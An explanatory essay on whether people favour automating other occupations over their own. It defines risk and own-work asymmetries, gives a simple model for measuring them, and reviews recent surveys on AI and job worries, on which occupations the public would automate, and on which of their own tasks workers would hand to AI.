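# Self-serving asymmetries in which work people think AI should automate

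## What does it mean to favour automating other people's work but not one's own?

People in the professions often see more room for artificial intelligence (AI) in other occupations than in their own. Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the law, calls this "not-us thinking" (Legal Talk Network, 2025, in an episode about his book *How to Think About AI*). Lawson's *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers* quotes the book's main example, in which doctors readily suggest AI for law, accounting and architecture but tend to resist it in health care. Lawyers, similarly, say that audit, journalism and management consulting are ripe for displacement but argue that AI suits legal practice and the courts only to a very limited degree.

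Susskind bases this observation on his long career, not on a count of doctors and lawyers, and his example combines two different attitudes. Lawyers who call audit ripe for displacement are making a forecast, while doctors who resist AI in health care are expressing a wish. A person can hold one attitude without the other. For example, an auditor may expect AI to take over her job within five years and hope that it does not. A *risk asymmetry* is the belief that AI threatens other people's jobs more than one's own. An *own-work asymmetry* exists when people support automating their own work less than people outside their occupation do.

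### Occupations, tasks and the use of AI at work

An occupation is a kind of job, such as nurse or accountant. A task is a piece of work within it, such as recording a patient's medication or reconciling accounts. Researchers in the United States usually take both from official lists. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) assign each worker an occupation from the government's Standard Occupational Classification, then show them the ten most important tasks listed for it in a federal database. Workers tick the tasks they perform, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code.

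*Automation* means AI doing a task or job in place of a person. *Augmentation* means AI helping a person who still does the job. People answer very differently depending on which they have in mind. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, a summary from Poznań University of Economics and Business, respondents accepted automation today for about 30% of the occupations, but 94–96% of them endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work. A question about "using AI in nursing" could therefore get broad support from people who would refuse to let AI replace nurses.

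"Automated" and "augmented" have a narrower sense in data on how people use chatbots. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classes a conversation as automated when the user asks Claude, the company's AI model, to complete a task with little or no further input, for instance to translate a document. On that definition, 45% of conversations on Claude's website in November 2025 were automated and 52% augmented, according to Anthropic (2026). A translator who has Claude translate a whole document has automated a task in this sense, but may well keep the job.

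Many American workers now use AI, though most use it lightly. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a separate study, with Gallup as a partner, in which 28% used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. According to the FRED Blog of the St. Louis Federal Reserve, 39.2% of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the past week. Generative AI accounted for only 6.3% of work hours in May, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Many people who answer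 a survey about automating an occupation have therefore had little chance to see AI do their own work, let alone anyone else's.

### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

Expecting other people's jobs to go first is a forecast, which events can prove right or wrong. In 2025 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted that venture capital might be one of the last fields in which people still work once AI does everything else, Fortune reported. He did not say that he wanted this to happen. Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users found that respondents worried more about other people losing their jobs than about losing their own. This finding is about perceived risk and doesn't show what automation those respondents would support.

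Own-work asymmetry concerns whether people want AI to take over other people's work, rather than whether they expect it to. A shopkeeper may want AI to do her accountant's work because it would cut her bills, even if she thinks this will not happen for decades.

Thinking automation right is a moral judgment, which can differ from what a person wants. A parent may want a cheap AI childminder and still think it wrong to leave a child with one, and a toll collector may dread losing his job while accepting that the public is entitled to the cheaper system. Friis and Riley tried to separate objections of principle from doubts about performance by asking respondents to consider AI that outperforms humans at lower cost, since only objections of principle should remain in that case. With that assumption, support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of occupations, according to the abstract in the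 blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Respondents still opposed automating another 12% of occupations because they found it morally repugnant. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91 and childcare workers 5.86, against 2.17 for file clerks.

People may want AI to take their dull tasks and leave them the rewarding ones. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), workers rated how open they were to automating their own tasks. Of the responses that were at least moderately open, 69% gave freeing time for high-value work as a reason. Some participants opposed automating content creation but wanted help with the repetitive parts of their workflow. When Anthropic asked its respondents what they hoped for in ten years, over half described meaningful work alongside AI or careers that still mattered, and just over half wanted AI to take the tedious parts.

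A person can favour automating other people's work but not their own without being self-serving. Suppose an accountant would let AI do her reconciliations but keep the client meetings for herself. If she would also let AI do a nurse's record-keeping but leave bedside care to the nurse, she is applying the same rule to both jobs. She makes an exception for herself only if she would automate the nurse's rewarding tasks but not her own.

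### Self-interest, self-serving bias and knowledge of the job

Andreessen's forecast "comes off as self-serving", according to Axios' *VC balances AI potential with avoiding its own extinction* (2025). "Self-serving" can mean either self-interested or biased. *Self-interest* is wanting an outcome because one gains from it, which a person can do knowingly and honestly. An accountant who says she opposes automation because she needs her salary is self-interested, but she has made no mistake. *Self-serving bias* is sincerely judging whatever favours oneself to be fair or true, without noticing that self-interest has influenced the judgement. The accountant has this bias if her need for a salary has led her to believe that accounting requires a human, and she would sincerely deny that her salary had influenced her.

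She may also simply know the job better than outsiders do. Andreessen gave this kind of reason when he granted that AI might become better at picking investments, but said that picking is the small part of the work and that much of the rest is judging how founders behave under pressure and maintaining relationships. Such knowledge is hard to pass on. *What will remain for people to do* describes an influential argument from 2003 that machines could do routine tasks, which people can explain fully, but not tasks that rest on tacit knowledge, which people struggle to put into words. AI can now do many tasks of the second kind, but the idea still helps to explain why outsiders might misjudge a job, because the people who do it cannot easily tell them what it takes.

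In Anthropic's survey, respondents with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than first-year workers did. The abilities respondents most often said AI would never have were judgment, awareness of context and reasoning about particular situations. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers have expertise that is hard for AI to mimic. That is plausible, but experienced workers also have more to lose and often do different tasks from beginners, so the gap doesn't show whether their lower estimates are self-serving.

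Inside knowledge can also mislead. In *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'*, Susskind argues that professionals who insist that clients need a trusted human adviser confuse means with ends. Clients want the outcome, he says, and will switch when something cheaper or better delivers it. If he is right, a lawyer can know exactly how lawyers work and still be wrong about whether anyone needs the work done that way.

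The three explanations lead to different predictions. If the accountant opposes automating her work out of self-interest, guaranteeing her income should soften her opposition. If she opposes it because of what she knows about the work, outsiders who spend a month in her office should move towards her view. Bias is harder to detect, but one sign would be that she accepts an argument against automating accounting and rejects the same argument about nursing, even though the two jobs are alike in the relevant respect.

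### A measure of own-work asymmetry

Suppose that people rate, from 0 to 100, how far they support AI taking over an occupation. A simple model splits each rating into parts:

support of person *i* for automating occupation *j* = *a*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ + *g* (only if *j* is *i*'s own occupation)

Here *a*ᵢ is the person's general attitude to automation, *m*ⱼ is how automatable the occupation seems to everyone, and *g* is how much people's ratings change because the work is their own. An own-work asymmetry is a negative *g*. If *g* is zero, people rate their own work as outsiders with the same general attitude would. If *g* is positive, they are more willing than those outsiders to have it automated.

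Take some invented ratings from nurses and accountants:

| | Support for automating accounting | Support for automating nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 70 | 20 |
| Accountants | 50 | 30 |

The accountants and the nurses each rate their own work lower for automation than the other group does. The accountants give accounting 50 where the nurses give it 70, and the nurses give nursing 20 where the accountants give it 30. This pattern is hard to see from either group's ratings alone, because both groups find accounting easier to automate. The accountants therefore favour automating their own work over nursing, even though they rate it lower than the nurses do.

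The two ratings that people gave their own work add up to 20 + 50 = 70, and the two that outsiders gave add up to 70 + 30 = 100. Both sums contain each group's general attitude once and each occupation's automatability once, so subtracting the second sum from the first cancels these. The first sum also contains *g* twice, so 2*g* = 70 − 100, and *g* = −15. The ratings also imply that nurses are 5 points more favourable to automation in general than accountants, and that accounting seems 35 points more automatable than nursing.

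The quick reading is also flawed because its result depends on who happens to answer. Nurses rate their own work 50 points below accounting, and accountants rate theirs 20 points above nursing. In a sample of 80 nurses and 20 accountants, people rate their own work an average of 36 points lower than the other occupation. With 20 nurses and 80 accountants, they rate it an average of 6 points higher, although nobody's views have changed. Real samples can be just as lopsided. About 30% of Anthropic's respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment.

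The calculation assumes that *g* is the same for both groups, and four ratings are too few to check this. It would help if both groups also rated an occupation that neither belongs to, such as bus driving. If nurses rated bus driving 5 points higher than accountants did, *g* would be −15 for both groups, as assumed. If both groups rated it the same, their general attitudes would be the same, and *g* would be −10 for nurses and −20 for accountants.

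The measured asymmetry also depends on how broadly "own work" is defined. The doctors in Susskind's example resisted AI in health care as a whole, which includes nursing. If doctors and nurses oppose automating each other's jobs, comparing the two groups will understate the asymmetry, so the outsiders should include people from distant occupations. *g* measures the size of a difference but not its cause, and fear for one's wages, bias or real knowledge of the job could each produce a value of −15.

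### What a survey has to ask

To detect *g*, researchers must record each respondent's occupation and have people inside and outside each occupation rate it, using the same wording and scale. Many surveys collect only one of these two sets of ratings. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), 202 workers in 22 occupations rated up to ten tasks they knew well. Such ratings can show which of their own tasks workers would give up, but without ratings from outsiders, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects the task or the fact that it is the respondent's own.

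Friis and Riley's survey contains 23,570 ratings from 2,357 people, ten each, spread over 940 occupations. If the researchers assigned occupations at random, each respondent had about a 1 in 94 chance of rating their own. The survey would then contain at most about 25 such ratings, which is very few for estimating *g*. A survey designed to estimate *g* would show all respondents their own occupation among several others.

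Researchers should word their questions as carefully as they choose their sample. They should ask separately whether respondents expect AI to take over the work, want it to, and think it would be right, and make clear that AI would replace the worker rather than assist them. They should also specify how well the AI performs, as Friis and Riley did. Otherwise, a nurse who imagines a poor AI and an accountant who imagines an excellent one are answering different questions.

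### Why it matters for public input into AI

These distinctions matter in practice because some methods for deciding how AI should behave start from what members of the public say they want. *Preference aggregation* is any rule, such as an average or a majority vote, that turns many people's stated preferences into one decision or set of values. A *public constitution* is a list of principles for an AI system's behaviour that organisers draw from members of the public. In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing and discuss the issue in moderated small groups.

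When people are asked whether AI should take over an occupation, those who do that work are usually a small minority of respondents. In a town of 1,000 adults with 20 nurses, where everyone else rated nursing as the accountants did, average support for automating nursing would be 29.8, compared with 30 if the nurses were not asked. Their objection would barely change the average, whether it came from fear for their wages or from knowing what patients need.

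## Do people think AI threatens other people's jobs more than their own?

In the United States and Britain, far more people expect AI to shrink the job market than worry about losing their own job to it. Part of that gap comes from how pollsters word their questions, and in some countries the gap is reversed.

### American polls in 2026

In a Gallup poll of 1,200 adults conducted August 3–24, 2026, 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Those under 45 worried more (34%) than those 45 and over (19%), according to a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026, *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作*).

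Gallup asks people with jobs whether they worry about several things "happening to you, personally, in the near future". One item, as worded in Gallup (2023), is "your job will become obsolete because of technology". The item doesn't mention AI, and it measures worry, not how likely workers think the loss is. In 2026 more workers worried about their job becoming obsolete (27%) than about being laid off (24%). That would be odd if both answers were forecasts, since people whose jobs become obsolete often get laid off.

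The one-year rise is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. In 2023 Gallup asked 491 workers the question, with a margin of error of 5 points. If the 2025 and 2026 samples were about that size, the margin of error on the change is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. However, a separate Gallup poll in February 2026 also found growing alarm that new technologies would replace workers' jobs (Sanders, 2026, Associated Press).

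Americans are much more pessimistic about the job market as a whole than about their own jobs. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 71% said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, and 5% said it would lead to more (Pew Research Center, 2026).

### How wording widens the gap

Gallup and Pew interviewed different people about different periods, so we can learn little from subtracting 27 from 71. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) is more useful because the same sample answered both kinds of question. Ipsos interviewed 1,533 Americans aged 18 to 75 who had a job or were close to the job market, between June 11 and 16. Only 6% of those with jobs said that AI would replace their own job, while 67% of the whole sample said that AI would make work worse across the US economy. Ipsos' *Know the New America & Beyond* (2026) reports the two figures together.

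The two questions measure different things. Respondents could choose among five answers about their own job, including that AI would have no effect and that it would leave them employed but make the work harder or less satisfying. They had only two choices about the economy, that AI would improve the worker experience or that it would worsen it "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers". Someone who expected more pressure but no job losses would probably have picked the second.

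| | Better | Worse | No effect | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own job (1,309 employed people) | 34% | 30% | 34% | 2% |
| Work across the US economy (1,533 people) | 30% | 67% | not offered | 3% |

The 30% in the first row consists of the 6% who expected AI to replace them and the 24% who expected it to make their job worse. If we leave out everyone who chose "no effect" or skipped the question, 47% (30 out of 64) expected a bad effect on their own job and 69% (67 out of 97) expected one on the economy, a gap of 22 points instead of 61. This assumes that people who chose "no effect" would have split like everyone else if forced to choose, which may be wrong. Even so, most of the 61 points come from comparing the loss of a job with any worsening of work.

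Ipsos also asked about AI's impact on the respondent's line of work, a level between the two, and 36% saw a positive impact while 28% saw a negative one. Young and Mendez note in *What workers are saying about AI* that workers who use AI are even more positive. So workers' pessimism is mostly about people further away than their own colleagues, which fits a risk asymmetry.

The size of the asymmetry varies between groups. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) found similar pessimism about the economy across race, gender, education and income, but people's views of their own jobs differed. Among workers earning less than $50,000, 10% expected AI to replace them, compared with 5% of high earners. Among Black workers, 12% expected this, compared with 4% of white workers. Nearly half of college graduates thought AI would improve their job, compared with 19% of people with a high school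 education. A tendency to think oneself lucky would not obviously explain these differences on its own. Workers with less money and education may have good reason to expect worse outcomes.

Polls of employed people also leave out those who have already lost their jobs. In the same survey, 41% of unemployed workers said AI was having a negative impact on their line of work, compared with 27% of employed ones.

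Fear for oneself can look common when the question is worded differently. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that finished on June 8, 2026. Ipsos' figure of 6% comes from the same month. But people can worry about something they think is unlikely, and a household may contain several workers. A teacher who feels safe but lives with a son who drives a taxi could be in the 53% and not in the 6%.

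### Other countries

In August 2025 YouGov polled nine Western countries. Depending on the country, 45–66% of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, while only 16–27% of workers worried about their current job.

More people were worried when YouGov asked about their future career. The share was 33–36% in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, and 21–28% in the five other countries, all in Western Europe. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the worried outnumbered the unworried by 10 percentage points. Some of the gap therefore reflects the time frame, since people may feel safe in their current job and still doubt that there will be one for them in fifteen years.

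Views about the job market vary more worldwide. Pew asked its question about jobs in 37 countries (Lippert et al., 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). In the median country, 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more and 25% were unsure, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). South Koreans and Australians were the most pessimistic, with 76% expecting fewer jobs. In Nigeria, slightly more people expected a gain (27%) than a loss (26%). The question was about the respondent's country, so the answers cannot show whether people think their own jobs are safer than other people's.

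A 61-country poll asked people how worried they were about AI replacing their own job. In high-income economies, the share who were worried was 20 points lower than the share who were not, but in low-income economies it was 7 points higher, according to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*. In Pakistan, where about half of respondents had no paid work and a quarter gave no answer, 13% were worried and 10% were not. Together with Pew's results, this suggests that people in poorer countries are less pessimistic about the job market than people in richer ones but more worried about their own jobs. The two polls used different samples and questions, so the comparison is rough.

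For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked the same people about themselves and about society. He surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in June and July 2026 with the polling organisation More in Common and support from Google DeepMind. A little over 2,000 people took part in each of Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The pollsters set quotas for age, gender, education and region so that each sample would resemble the country's working population.

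Jacobs built two scores from the answers. The personal score averages four items on how likely AI is to replace the respondent's job within ten years, how likely it is to change the job significantly, and how it will affect job quality and the number of jobs in the respondent's industry. The societal score averages five items on AI's expected effects on job quality and job numbers nationwide, the economy, the country in general and national politics. Workers in Britain and the United States saw AI as a greater threat to society than to themselves, while workers in Denmark, and especially in India, saw the reverse.

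Danes had the lowest fear of being replaced of the four countries, so the Danish result does not mean that they are unusually afraid for their jobs. More Danes also expected AI to help the economy than to harm it, by 24 points. A personal score can exceed a societal one either because people feel threatened themselves or because they think society will do well.

People in India do seem to see AI as a threat to their own careers, as 27% of respondents named automation by AI as the greatest danger to their career over the next decade. But Jacobs surveyed people online, where 77% of the Indian sample had a university degree and 84% did white-collar work. AI handles these workers' tasks best, so the result may not hold for Indian workers in general.

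The scores are also hard to compare. A software developer who is sure that AI will change her job gets a higher personal threat score, even if she looks forward to the change. The societal score has no such item, but it includes politics, which has little to do with jobs. Someone who thinks AI will harm elections but not employment would therefore appear to fear for other people's work. Jacobs's results show that the gap between personal and societal worry differs between countries, but they do not cleanly measure risk asymmetry.

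Jacobs also asked workers whether AI would replace their job within ten years, and 37% said this was at least somewhat likely. White-collar workers were more likely to say so (40%) than manual and service workers (29%). As Jacobs points out, this matches the evidence on which occupations AI could automate, so workers who play down their own risk can still be right about whose risk is higher.

### Has the gap narrowed since 2017?

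In a 2017 poll by the news site Quartz, 91% of respondents saw no risk to their own job. Gallup's first reading, from August of that year, is close to this, with 87% of workers not worried that technology would make their job obsolete. Worry has roughly doubled since then:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers worried their job will become obsolete | 13% | 15% | 17% | 15% | 22% | 20% | 27% |

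In 2017, Gallup asked a slightly different question, about jobs becoming "obsolete or unnecessary", but that wording would, if anything, have raised that year's figure. Most of the increase came after 2021, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

It is less clear whether the gap between people's fears for their own jobs and for other people's has narrowed, because fears for the job market have grown too. The share of Americans who expect fewer jobs rose by seven points between Pew's surveys of August 2024 and June 2026. Gallup's figure for workers' own jobs rose by the same amount between August 2025 and August 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans had become less positive about AI in 2026, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical about its effect on jobs. People are much less likely than in 2017 to think their own jobs are safe, but they may be about as likely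 as they were two years ago to think their jobs are safer than other people's.

Gallup found no sign that workers worry less once they have used AI and seen its limits. It suggests that frequent users, unlike people who rarely use AI, have to consider whether they are still needed. This need not conflict with Young and Mendez's finding that users are more positive about AI's effect on their line of work. A translator may find that AI makes her faster and also notice that her agency now needs fewer translators. Neither finding shows that using AI changes people's views, since workers in exposed jobs also use it most.

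### What AI researchers expected for themselves

If people think their own jobs are safe mainly because they know little about AI, AI researchers should be less likely to think so. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would be able to do various jobs better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast gave an even chance of this happening by 2027 for truck driving, 2031 for retail sales and 2053 for surgery. The researchers expected AI research to be the last of the survey's four occupations to reach that point.

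This looks like Susskind's "not-us thinking", but the researchers' order is also reasonable, because as long as machines cannot do some job, AI researchers still have to work out how they could. The survey did not ask surgeons or truck drivers the same questions, so we don't know whether outsiders would have expected AI research to be automated any earlier.

The forecasts were also inconsistent. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but thought it would take about 120 years before machines could do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers put the automation of every occupation at 2116, 48 years earlier than the 2022 forecast of 2164. When forecasts can change that much between rounds, a gap of a few decades between surgery and AI research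 is weak evidence that the researchers were partial to their own work.

Some of the 2016 forecasts have turned out to be too late. The researchers expected AI to write a good high school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. AI also came early to work like their own, judging by how many Claude users in Anthropic's survey worked in computing. Programming is only part of AI research, but the researchers probably placed their own job too late in the order of automation.

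### Why a gap need not be a mistake

Suppose AI will eliminate 15% of jobs over the next ten years and every worker faces the same risk. Each worker can truthfully say, "Other people will lose their jobs, but I probably won't." About 15 in every 100 will lose their jobs anyway, but that doesn't mean their prediction was biased.

The risks need not be equal. If 25 of the 100 workers each have a 48% risk and the other 75 each have a 4% risk, the expected number of losses is 12 + 3 = 15. Even the workers in the riskiest jobs will probably keep them. In general, if worker *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of losing their job, the expected share of jobs lost is the average of all the *p*ᵢ. If nobody's risk exceeds one half, the average can't either, but it can take any value below that. It would be a contradiction for everyone to say "probably not me" only if they also expected more than half of all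 jobs to be lost.

This shows how little a yes-or-no question reveals. Suppose a share *f* of workers say they will probably lose their job, meaning they put the risk at one half or more, and the rest put it below one half. The average risk must then lie between *f*/2 and (1 + *f*)/2. The average is at the lower limit if the pessimists all put the risk at exactly one half and everyone else puts it at zero, and it approaches the upper limit if the pessimists are certain and everyone else is just under one half. For the 6% in Ipsos' survey, the range is 3% to 53%, so the survey answers are compatible with AI eliminating almost no jobs or about half of them.

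The questions about the job market have the opposite weakness. Someone who expects 2% fewer jobs and someone who expects 60% fewer both count towards Pew's 71%. The number of jobs can also fall without anyone being dismissed if employers hire less, as many of the companies Anthropic interviewed did. If that continues, a nurse or clerk who says there will be fewer jobs but hers is safe may be right about both, and people who are still at school will find fewer jobs open to them.

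Different time spans add to the gap, because Pew asked about a 20-year period and Gallup asked about the near future. If 15% of jobs disappeared over 20 years at a steady rate, a worker's risk over the next two years would be only 1.6%. A 60-year-old could also expect large job losses by 2046 without fearing for her own job, because she will have retired by then.

To detect optimism, researchers would have to ask workers for both the percent chance that AI will eliminate their own job within ten years and the percentage of all current jobs that it will eliminate in that time. In a representative sample, the average answers to the two questions should be equal. If workers put their own risk at 8% on average and the total loss at 15%, they are too optimistic about themselves compared with what they expect for everyone. Researchers could not tell from these numbers alone which belief is wrong,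 since workers might be right about their own jobs, which they know well, and too gloomy about the rest of the economy, which they mostly know from the news.

None of the polls from 2025 and 2026 collected both numbers. Jacobs comes closest, because he asked about a fixed period and let people rate the likelihood from certain to very unlikely. But "somewhat likely" could mean 30% to one worker and 70% to another, and he asked about AI's impact on job numbers nationwide, not the share of jobs that would be lost. Even if "somewhat likely" always meant at least 50%, his 37% would put the average risk anywhere between about 19% and 69%. The polls show that many people, at least in rich countries, think AI threatens others' jobs more than their own, but not whether they are wrong to think so.

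### A forecast is not a wish

Even if these forecasts were proven to be biased, that would not show that people want AI to take over other people's work. Experiments on which policies people support are better evidence of what they want, because participants say what they think should happen.

People who expect AI to do more of their own work don't always oppose it. Compared with other workers in Denmark and India, those who used AI in their job thought AI was more likely to automate that job but less of a threat to society. Pew's 71% likewise includes both people who dread a future with fewer jobs and people who would be glad to work less.

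## Do people want AI to take over others' work more than their own?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers have asked people which occupations AI should take over, and they have asked workers which of their own tasks they would hand to AI. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people inside and outside an occupation the same question about automating it. Several studies come close, and some of their results point against a preference for automating others' work.

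### Which occupations the public would automate

Friis and Riley's survey gives the broadest view of what outsiders want. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that participants rated each occupation twice, first for current AI and then for better, cheaper AI.

Nearly all the occupations participants rated were other people's, yet they supported using current AI to automate only 30% of them. If they were keen to automate everyone else's work, that share would have been much higher.

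For 42% of occupations, the public did not support automation even by the better AI. These include nuclear power reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article that the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics reposted. They also include the occupations that participants found morally repugnant to automate, such as funeral directors, athletes and artists.

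An own-work asymmetry would be easier to see in some occupations than in others. If outsiders already reject automating therapy, therapists can hardly rate it much lower. Cashiers have more room to disagree, because the public is willing to automate their work even before AI can fully do it. A test that covered only professions like therapy could miss an asymmetry that exists elsewhere. According to the abstract of Friis and Riley's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, the occupations that the public protects also tend to pay more, so the workers with most reason to disagree with outsiders are often lower-paid.

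The survey is more reliable for broad patterns than for single occupations because it has only about 25 ratings per occupation (23,570 in total). If ratings on the seven-point repugnance scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error for one occupation's average is about 0.8 points. That margin is small enough to distinguish clergy (5.91) from file clerks (2.17), but not from marriage and family therapists (5.64).

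SUFE reports that Friis and Riley did not ask participants whether they would be comfortable with AI taking over their own occupation. Riley thinks people may become less comfortable once automation begins, because "there will be more at stake". This is a reasonable guess about how people would react if their own jobs were affected, but the survey cannot confirm it.

People can also have selfish reasons to protect jobs they don't do themselves. Semafor's *Americans worry robots will take jobs but not theirs survey shows* reports that most Americans would be comfortable with robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% with robots in the self-checkout area. They were answering as customers, and a shopper who enjoys chatting with the cashier may want to keep the cashier for that reason rather than out of generosity.

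Smaller studies cannot fill the gap. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), an analysis of how people reason about whether a use of AI is acceptable, included a survey of about 102 people on AI replacing workers. Of these, 11 worked in educational services and 7 in retail. Even if all 11 education workers had rated teaching on a scale from 0 to 100, the margin of error on their average would be about 18 points, assuming a standard deviation of 30.

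### Which of their own tasks workers would hand over

The best evidence on insiders comes from WORKBank, the database that Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford built for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, they collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations. All were tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month, and workers rated only those they said they knew.

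For each task, workers imagined an AI that could do the whole task and rated how much they wanted the AI to do it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they worried about losing their job. The researchers averaged the ratings for each task.

The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1% of tasks and 4 or higher for 7.1%. It was 2 ("slightly") or lower for only 6.2%. So workers were open to handing over a good deal of their own work, though they rarely wanted AI to take over a task entirely.

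Many of their reasons had to do with making the job better. They cited the task's repetitiveness for 46.6% of ratings of 3 or more, a chance to improve quality for the same share, and stress for 25.5%. Outsiders don't get this relief when the task is automated, which could make them less favourable than the people who do the work.

However, workers tended to want less automation for tasks where they worried more about job loss (a rank correlation of −0.22) and for tasks they enjoyed more (−0.28). Both correlations are weak, with job-loss worry accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ranking of tasks and enjoyment for about 8%. Workers who fear for their jobs may also differ in other ways, such as how well AI performs their tasks.

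The workers rarely brought up replacement. In recorded interviews, 28% expressed fear or other negative feelings when describing how they might use AI. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, and 23% (about 6% of the whole sample) feared that it would replace them. However, Shao and colleagues warn that some workers may have withheld honest answers because they worried about job security or surveillance. A worker who wants to be rid of a task may keep quiet if the employer might then cut the job, which would make workers look more protective of their work than they are.

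Workers' low ratings for automating their own tasks are not always self-serving, since outsiders sometimes share their view. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks received an average rating above 3 from workers, far below the overall figure. Friis and Riley's participants, nearly all of whom were not artists, also found it repugnant to automate artists.

### Why subtracting one survey from the other fails

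Comparing the 46.1% of tasks that workers would largely hand over with the share of occupations that the public would automate gives opposite results depending on which of Friis and Riley's figures one uses. Workers look 16 points more willing to automate their own work than outsiders are if one uses the 30% for current AI, but 12 points less willing if one uses the 58% for a better and cheaper AI.

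Whichever figure is used, the two surveys are not directly comparable, because one counts tasks and the other counts occupations. Suppose an accountant has ten tasks and would like AI to do five of them, but wants to keep her job. If every worker were like her, workers would support automating 50% of tasks in a task survey and 0% of occupations in an occupation survey.

The wording also differs. Shao and colleagues asked about AI doing a task "for you", which suggests that the worker will keep the job and gain free time. Friis and Riley asked about AI taking over a whole occupation. An outsider who answered Shao and colleagues' question about an accountant's invoices might well be as positive as the accountant.

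The surveys also cover different jobs. The Stanford team left out work done away from a computer, while Friis and Riley's list includes childcare workers, clergy and bakers. If the public is more protective of hands-on care than of office work, outsiders will look more protective than insiders because they rated more care jobs.

Finally, both percentages depend on a cut-off. If Shao and colleagues had set theirs at an average of 4 instead of 3, they would have reported support for automating 7% of tasks instead of 46%. Comparing averages on the same scale would be better than comparing percentages, but the averages would still have to come from asking the same question about the same tasks.

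### Insiders and outsiders judging the same tasks

In part of the Stanford study, workers and 52 AI experts answered the same question about how much collaboration between a person and an AI each task would need, from none at all to essential. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about 26%.

Workers therefore saw more need for people in their own jobs than the experts did. Editing was the only occupation whose workers mostly considered human involvement essential, while the experts gave that rating only to mathematicians and aerospace engineers. The experts thought AI could handle most tasks alone in 16 of the 104 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

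The gap could come from bias, but it could also arise because the experts knew more about AI and the workers knew more about the jobs. Respondents were also judging what a task needs, not what they wanted. The researchers would have had to also ask ordinary workers from other occupations to separate workers' bias from experts' knowledge of AI.

The pattern of disagreement is also weaker evidence of self-interest than it seems. In five of the ten occupations with the most disagreement, the experts mostly saw no need for people. This could mean that workers resist AI most when it most threatens their jobs. But when experts choose the bottom of a scale, workers can only disagree by choosing a higher rating, so large gaps would appear there even if everyone answered impartially and with some random error.

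*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the right design. In the study, 202 workers rated 171 tasks from their own occupations, and 197 software and AI developers rated tasks from the same list. But the question both groups answered was what character an AI should have when it helps with a task. Workers preferred systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination.

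In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), tax advisers in Germany estimated how far machines could automate their own work and that of auditors, tax clerks and certified tax assistants. They judged their own and other people's work on the same scale, but they were estimating what is technically possible, so their answers don't show which work they wanted automated.

### Delegating at work and at home

People also hand over work outside their jobs. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each participant rated one scenario from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance, physical health and professional work. The main question closely resembled the Stanford one. Participants imagined an AI that could do the whole task and said how much of the task they would want the AI to do, from none to all.

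Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel to AI than mental health, physical health and professional tasks. Caution about serious mistakes would explain their reluctance in the last three areas better than partiality to their own jobs, since an AI that handles health would often replace doctors and therapists. Taken alone, the contrast between travel and professional work would fit such partiality, because an AI that books a trip may replace a travel agent, while an AI that does participants' professional tasks replaces the participants themselves.

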